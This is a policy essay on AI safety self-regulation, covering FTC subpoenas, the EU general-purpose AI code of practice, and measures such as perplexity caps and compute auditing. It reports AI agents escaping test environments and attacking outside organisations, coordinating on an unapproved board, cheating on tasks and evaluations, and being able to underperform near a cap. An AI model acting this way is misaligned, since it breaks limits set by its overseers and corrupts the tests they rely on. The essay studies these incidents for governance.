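In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. When Trump presented the September accord, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with wrongdoing, and did not mention the FTC.

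The FTC's power to punish deception fits safety pledges less well than privacy policies. A customer who pays for a chatbot may care whether it keeps conversations private, but it would be harder to prove that the company's threshold for biological weapons influenced the purchase. It is also almost impossible to prove that a company broke a promise to make "best efforts". A company that openly changes its policy, as Anthropic did in February, isn't deceiving anyone about the future. And the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company violating it, which took about eight years in Facebook's case.

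The FTC's power over deception also affects the companies that promise the most. A developer that says nothing about safety can't mislead anyone about it, so lawyers have a reason to advise fewer or vaguer promises. SB 53 limits this effect for large developers in California by requiring them to publish a framework. Elsewhere, the FTC can still use its separate power over unfair practices, which doesn't require a broken promise, but it must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

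## The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the EU, the companies that signed the White House and Seoul pledges also have legal duties, whether or not they sign anything. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which makes the code a form of co-regulation. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to punish developers that break the Act, and it is now reportedly preparing its first formal investigations.

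### What the law requires

The Commission's guidelines set the lower threshold for these rules at about 10^23 computing operations used in training, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks,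 manipulation and loss of human control among such harms.

The Act sets out these duties in a few lines and doesn't specify which tests a provider should run or how much risk is too much. The code, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter deals with systemic risk.

The European Commission and a board of national representatives have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission also offered signatories lighter supervision, committing in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus on whether they keep to the code. But under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

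The Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, a power much like the one Australia's eSafety Commissioner has.

### How the experts wrote it

Companies wrote or negotiated nearly all the internet codes, but the Commission appointed independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting of this one. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. The participants commented on three drafts, which appeared in November and December 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May.

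The code became shorter and narrower during drafting. The March draft had 18 commitments, and the final code has 12, ten of them in the safety chapter. The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every developer of a top model must assess. The December draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies had complained that the earlier drafts asked for more than the Act did. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the change weakened it.

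The final version is a compromise. The same four risks remain compulsory. A signatory must also consider whether its model threatens public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but it decides for itself which of these threats are systemic risks.

Campaigners objected that the chairs held separate workshops for model providers. The process was still more open than the rewriting of the hate speech code, when the Commission and the companies left out the groups that had done the testing.

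### One model from start to finish

Suppose a company is training a model, the training will take more than 10^25 operations, and the only danger in question is that the model could help criminals break into computer networks.

The company first notifies the Commission and writes a safety framework, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Seoul pledge also required a framework but made no one responsible for reading it.

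Next, the company identifies the risks. Cyberattacks are on the compulsory list, so it must describe realistic scenarios, such as a gang using the model to attack hospitals. It then tests the model, gathers other evidence and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under a general principle in the safety chapter, signatories will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The standard should therefore rise as testing improves, unlike the hate speech code's fixed target of 50%.

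Under Commitment 4, the company then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to continue developing the model or release it. For example, a company might build 100 simulated corporate networks and resolve not to release a model that can break into more than 20 of them without human help. Suppose the model breaks into 14. The company has to allow a safety margin, since skilled users may discover abilities that the tests missed. If it thinks better prompting could raise the result by half, to 21, the model is over the limit. If it expects a rise of only a fifth, to about 17, the release can go ahead. Two careful companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model.

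A company whose model is over the limit can add safeguards and test again. It might train the model to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious accounts or at first release the model only to vetted customers. It must also protect the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.

Independent outside evaluators must test the model too. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption avoids repeating tests on minor updates. The second is more worrying because few organisations can test for these dangers, and in a shortage companies would be excused just when many new models need testing.

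By the time it releases the model, the company must give the AI Office a model report explaining its decision. The company must also name the people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the system works.

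After release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report that the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines vary more by type of incident than those in the California and New York laws.

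CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. That was a fair judgement when the code appeared, because the companies' own safety frameworks scored poorly in 2025.

### Who signed and who refused

In spring 2026, the Commission's list had 28 companies that had signed the whole code. Euronews counted 26 on the first list in August 2025. Most signatories are small companies for which the safety chapter is optional, so the total is not very informative. The most important signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

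Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta apparently did not object to codes in general, because it later signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission.

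xAI said that it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It must therefore prove in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

No Chinese developer is on the list, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release some of the most capable models that anyone can download. They don't appear to have explained their absence publicly. Apple and Nvidia are missing too.

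The large signatories stayed as enforcement approached. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) listed the same leading companies in late July 2026. Signatories of the disinformation code, by contrast, gave up almost a third of their measures before it became subject to audit. One likely reason for the difference is that companies can opt out of a whole chapter of the AI code but not out of individual measures within it. Another is that a company that leaves the AI code must still meet the Act's requirements, whereas dropping a disinformation measure could end the duty to do the work.

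### What refusal costs

The European Commission says that companies that do not sign the code must report the measures they have taken and show how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

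This changes the costs in the three-firm example, in which complying cost a firm 6 and staying out cost nothing. Suppose the legal duties alone cost 5, and a company outside the code spends another 2 on justifying its own methods and answering extra questions. Staying out then costs 7 and signing costs 6, so a company would sign even if it cared nothing for the industry's reputation. If the extra questions never come, staying out costs only slightly more than 5, and the same company would not sign.

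Everyone faces the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

For the first year after the duties took effect, the AI Office helped companies comply but could not punish them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into line, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market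 access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way, and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The consultancy Nemko Digital describes a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that concerned only copyright, so it is unclear how many developers have had to answer questions about safety.

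The hacks of that summer are the harder cases. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

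These questions suggest that the code's incident reports had not given the Commission complete information. A signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, yet four months after the first disclosure officials were still trying to count the incidents. The companies may have sent reports that nobody has published, or they may believe that the reporting rules don't cover tests of unreleased models.

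The Commission has not announced any fines or published any evaluation of a model. Bloomberg's sources say it is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. In September, another spokesman pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

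Both companies signed the whole code, so signing doesn't spare a company from questions. It is still unknown whether companies that didn't sign face more questions, as the Commission warned. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, but the reported investigations concern only the two signatories.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this means the Commission cannot act on the hacks. Bloomberg's sources thought the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption would presumably be harder to claim if one of the models involved was already on sale.

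The safety chapter, by contrast, covers a model's whole lifecycle, including decisions made during development. If the lawyers are right, a signatory's promises about internal testing go further than its legal duties. The Commission could then criticise a company for breaking those promises but might be unable to fine it, which would leave that part of the code with little more force than the Seoul pledge.

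Staffing is the other limit. The AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, as Soares reports. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. The Swiss policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like. Four months is not long by EU standards, since the Commission took two years to fine X under the DSA. But leading developers release new models every few months, so a two-year investigation might finish long after the company had replaced the model.

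The code has had a modest effect so far on what companies publish. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders therefore can't check compliance by counting published documents, the way METR did for the Seoul deadline.

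### Codes under three EU laws

The DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016, also give codes a legal role. The table compares their codes with the AI code.

| | AI Act | DSA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | Companies, with the Commission's encouragement | Trade associations and similar bodies |
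| Who approves it | The Commission and a board of national representatives | The Commission and a board of national regulators | A data protection authority |
| Who checks signatories | The AI Office | For the largest platforms, a yearly auditor whom the platform pays | An accredited monitoring body |
| What signing brings | A simpler way to show compliance, and possibly a smaller fine | It can count as a measure against risk | It can help to show compliance, and authorities consider it when setting fines |
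| Maximum fine under the law | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 6% of turnover | 4% of turnover or €20 million |

The GDPR has the most developed system for policing signatories. The monitoring body must be independent and expert, it must handle complaints, and it can suspend or exclude a company that breaks the code. Authorities can also fine the monitoring body if it neglects its job. But few codes have completed the approval process. The first two EU-wide codes, both for cloud computing companies, were approved in 2021, three years after the law took effect.

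The AI code has no monitoring body and no yearly audit. The AI Office supervises companies itself, so they don't choose or pay their inspector. But this leaves all the work to a small office, whereas the DSA requires platforms to pay for a full audit every year, whatever its quality. The AI Office could combine the two methods by relying on outside auditors for routine checks and keeping its own staff for the hardest cases.

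### Does the code go beyond the law?

Meta's complaint is partly correct, because the code goes further than Article 55 of the Act. The article requires providers to evaluate their models but not to use independent outside evaluators, and it doesn't include the code's rules on who inside the company is responsible for risk. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. The US administration also criticised the code.

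A company that refuses to sign must still expect its methods to be compared with the code, so the code becomes the standard even for companies that rejected it. This weakens the usual reply that nobody has to sign. Griffin made the same criticism of codes under the DSA.

Companies have to turn the Act's general wording into specific practices in any case. A company can't show that it has adequately assessed a model's risks without choosing tests, limits and people to take responsibility. Without a code, the Commission and eventually the courts would settle those details one case at a time, which would create more uncertainty than the code does. To ease the burden, the Commission also accepted that signatories might need time to carry out every measure, and said it would treat them as acting in good faith.

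### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Civil society groups make the opposite complaint. In November 2026 three of them, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with support from researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market, according to Uuk's newsletter.

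The simulated networks example shows why this matters, since the company picks the tests, the limit and the margin for error. Competition gives it a reason to choose a limit its next model will stay within.

Defenders can answer that nobody yet knows enough to fix one limit for all models. A limit set in 2025 would probably be out of date by now, and regulators would have had to get most of their evidence from the companies themselves. This justifies letting companies propose their limits, but not letting them make the final decision. Under the Act they don't, because the Commission can find a company's risk assessment inadequate and require changes.

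The AI Office's ability to discover violations in time depends on verification. It has opened a confidential channel for employees to report them, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much inspectors can learn from inside a company, and the AI Office can demand similar access without the company's consent.

Tightening the code will be harder. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, but an updated text binds only the companies that sign it, and any signatory can withdraw at any time. If a new version set common risk limits, a company that disliked them could leave and defend its own limits under the Act. The company's legal duties would not change, but the AI Office would have to argue with it about its methods from the beginning.

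## Where AI safety differs from internet abuse

The record of the internet codes is a guide to AI safety codes only as far as internet abuse and AI safety are alike. The two problems differ in what outsiders can check, how to set a limit, how often harm occurs, how many companies matter and what companies give up to keep a promise.

### What an outsider can test

Dutch hotline staff could check whether a host had acted on a notice by opening the web page a day later. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model by giving it tasks, and can publish the results. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that the security company Gray Swan opened on 1 December 2026, has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan wrote 17 sets of tests and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

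*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one set of tests that measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

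| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and in none of the others. Small differences near the top therefore mean little. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

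The ranking also changes with the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports how well agents resist instructions that attackers hide in the material they read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of following such instructions over 15 attacks, although another Google model cheated the most. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed them 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.

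Recognising when an AI agent cheats is harder than checking whether an image is still online. Researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot it, and both can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

Cheating can also spoil tests of other abilities, because a model may seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's testing institute (AISI), reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1% (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Under the hate speech code, companies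 did better when they knew a test was under way. With AI, the model itself may recognise a test, so keeping the date secret from the company isn't enough.

Much of the danger also arises before release, when outsiders can't see it. Faisal recounts that in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its role. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard of them.

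Developers could let outsiders see more of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Evelyn Aswad asks whether checks that a company permits amount to meaningful oversight. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that such checks can produce unwelcome findings, but a company can withdraw its permission.

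On this point, AI safety codes resemble the disinformation code more than the hotlines. Only the platforms knew how many people saw a false post, and their reports gave little detail until the law required audits.

### Choosing a yardstick

The hotlines took their standard from criminal law. Laws on advanced AI mostly use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to record but becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to do more with the same amount.

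In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, based on perplexity. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text, or token, in a huge collection of writing. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about that token, and the "loss" is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the model gave the correct token an average probability of about 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

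Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70 to 0.68. He wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

AI companies would have to agree on a safety code quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The EU's AI code requires a review only every two years.

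Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It misses what models learn in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. Developers can shift the number by changing the mix of training material or the format of the test. And a cap on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his figures, which use Anthropic's own index of ability:

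| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a strong objection to using loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements.

The companies' scores aren't comparable either, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same program equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company's software splits the program into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.80 per token. If the other's splits it into 1,250, its loss is 0.64, and a rule against losses below 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word,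 so a limit that didn't adjust for this would stop it first. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to object, but the figures for OpenAI's own models still support Kaplan.

Measuring loss per character on a text that an outside body holds would fix the comparison, but developers would still be tempted to cheat. An internet host wants its removal record to look as good as possible, whereas an AI developer near a cap wants its model to look weak, and it is easier to do badly on a test than to do well.

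Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. The alternatives have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that direct tests are struggling to keep up with the models.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, cutting it from 66% to 20% in their example. Companies would log every job with its purpose, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen concede that simple logging would leave loopholes, but think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Someone must also decide which work counts toward the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities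 activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than let companies relabel research that speeds up AI. The share of computing power is harder to fake than loss, but auditors need far more access to check it.

### Events that have not happened

Internet abuse is common enough to measure. The Dutch monitor checked 2,971 addresses in seven weeks, and a random sample of that size would estimate the removal rate to within about two percentage points. Nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes this way, because none has happened.

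Suppose that developers' safeguards leave either a 1% or a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, and that an observer considers the two equally likely. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99% in the first case and 90% in the second. After one such year, the probability that the true risk is 10% falls from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. Ten years without a catastrophe would reduce it to 28%, and it would take 31 to bring it below 5%. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers release more capable models every few months. A year without a catastrophe therefore can't show that a code works or that nobody needed it.

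Smaller failures are common enough to count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 121 severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and their number rises with the number of users, much as the IWF's totals rise with the number of analysts. A shared reporting rule and a measure of agent use would make such figures more useful.

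However, the rate of small failures can be a poor guide to the risk of large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe, but slips and falls have different causes from explosions. For AI there is some evidence of a link. According to InternetUA, Anthropic's research in August found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, though nobody knows how often small failures lead to large ones.

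This difference applies only to part of AI safety. Fraud, fake nude pictures and hijacked agents already produce enough cases to measure, so a code on those harms could set targets and publish results, as the hotlines do.

### Few developers, many copies

Under the free-rider model, AI codes have one advantage over internet abuse codes, because only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. Van Eeten and colleagues found that 50 internet providers accounted for just over half of the world's infected computers.

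Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain to stop refusing harmful requests. When abuse images moved from Dutch hosts to other servers, a hotline could still write to the new host. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies. A hash won't identify them reliably either, because even light retraining changes the file.

The results only partly support the idea that the danger lies with companies outside the codes. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's test. Nvidia and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed the Seoul commitments, as had Google and xAI, whose closed models did worse still. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code, but Mistral, which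 came last, had signed both. The index appeared shortly before the EU could enforce its rules, so it offers little evidence of what enforcement can do.

Customers may be able to influence developers that codes don't reach. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says that a business planning to run an open-weight model for its staff will want to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. If large buyers and cloud companies refused models that failed tests of this behavior, they would have power like that of the big mail providers, though they couldn't stop a criminal from running a copy at home.

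### What a delay costs

A host can delete an image in a few minutes, but a developer that delays a model can lose its lead. A company with a turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion under the EU's AI Act. A three-month delay that cut its annual sales by 5% would cost it €2 billion in revenue, more than the fine. For such a company, the Commission's power to take a model off the market is a more serious threat than the fine.

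Internet companies have sometimes taken costly steps too. NFOrce parted with the customers behind most of its illegal addresses, and Pornhub deleted nearly two thirds of its videos. But most AI promises, such as publishing a framework, reporting incidents or hiring an auditor, cost a large developer very little. The internet record therefore applies fairly directly to those promises, but less well to promises to stop.

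Developers have nevertheless stopped some work without a binding rule. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", though The Rupture Brief notes that the essay disclosing the pause named no outside verifier. Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning while calling for a slower pace worldwide, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they show that companies will stop after a scare, which is easier than stopping over a worrying test result.

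### When competitors agree to hold back

A joint limit would keep a cautious company from losing its lead, but rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers pause together when a model fails a safety test, and named competition law as a major obstacle.

The EU treaty's ban on anti-competitive agreements expressly mentions those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

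A lawsuit can end a code before a court rules on it. In August 2024 X sued an alliance of advertisers that had set common standards for the content their advertisements could appear beside, accusing it of organising a boycott. The alliance closed within days, saying the case had drained its resources.

These rules might still permit a safety limit. In 1999 the Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing the least efficient models, because buyers and the environment would benefit. Developers could also act separately, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which each company adopts the limits individually. But the more closely companies coordinate those separate decisions, the more they resemble an agreement. A government-imposed limit is the surest solution, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, but it would no longer be self-regulation.

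### Other comparisons

Some writers think internet codes are the wrong model for AI safety. Notice and takedown is designed to respond to harmful material after someone reports it. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, argues that society can't merely react to a technology that might threaten human existence. It cites nuclear energy and synthetic biology as precedents and suggests an international agency that could inspect the most advanced projects.

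The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the United States is a better model for measuring AI safety. Its inspectors go inside the plants, and an operator with a poor rating can pay more for insurance. But engineers have studied for decades the main ways nuclear plants fail, and AI developers have no equivalent knowledge to share.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They liken AI to electricity and the internet, expect its effects to unfold over decades, and prefer to strengthen society's defences against many kinds of harm. If they are right, the internet codes are a good guide for AI safety codes, and the lack of data on catastrophes matters less. The disagreement is over whether the first serious accidents will be small enough for governments and companies to correct their rules afterwards, as the Dutch did when hosts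 ignored the 24-hour norm.
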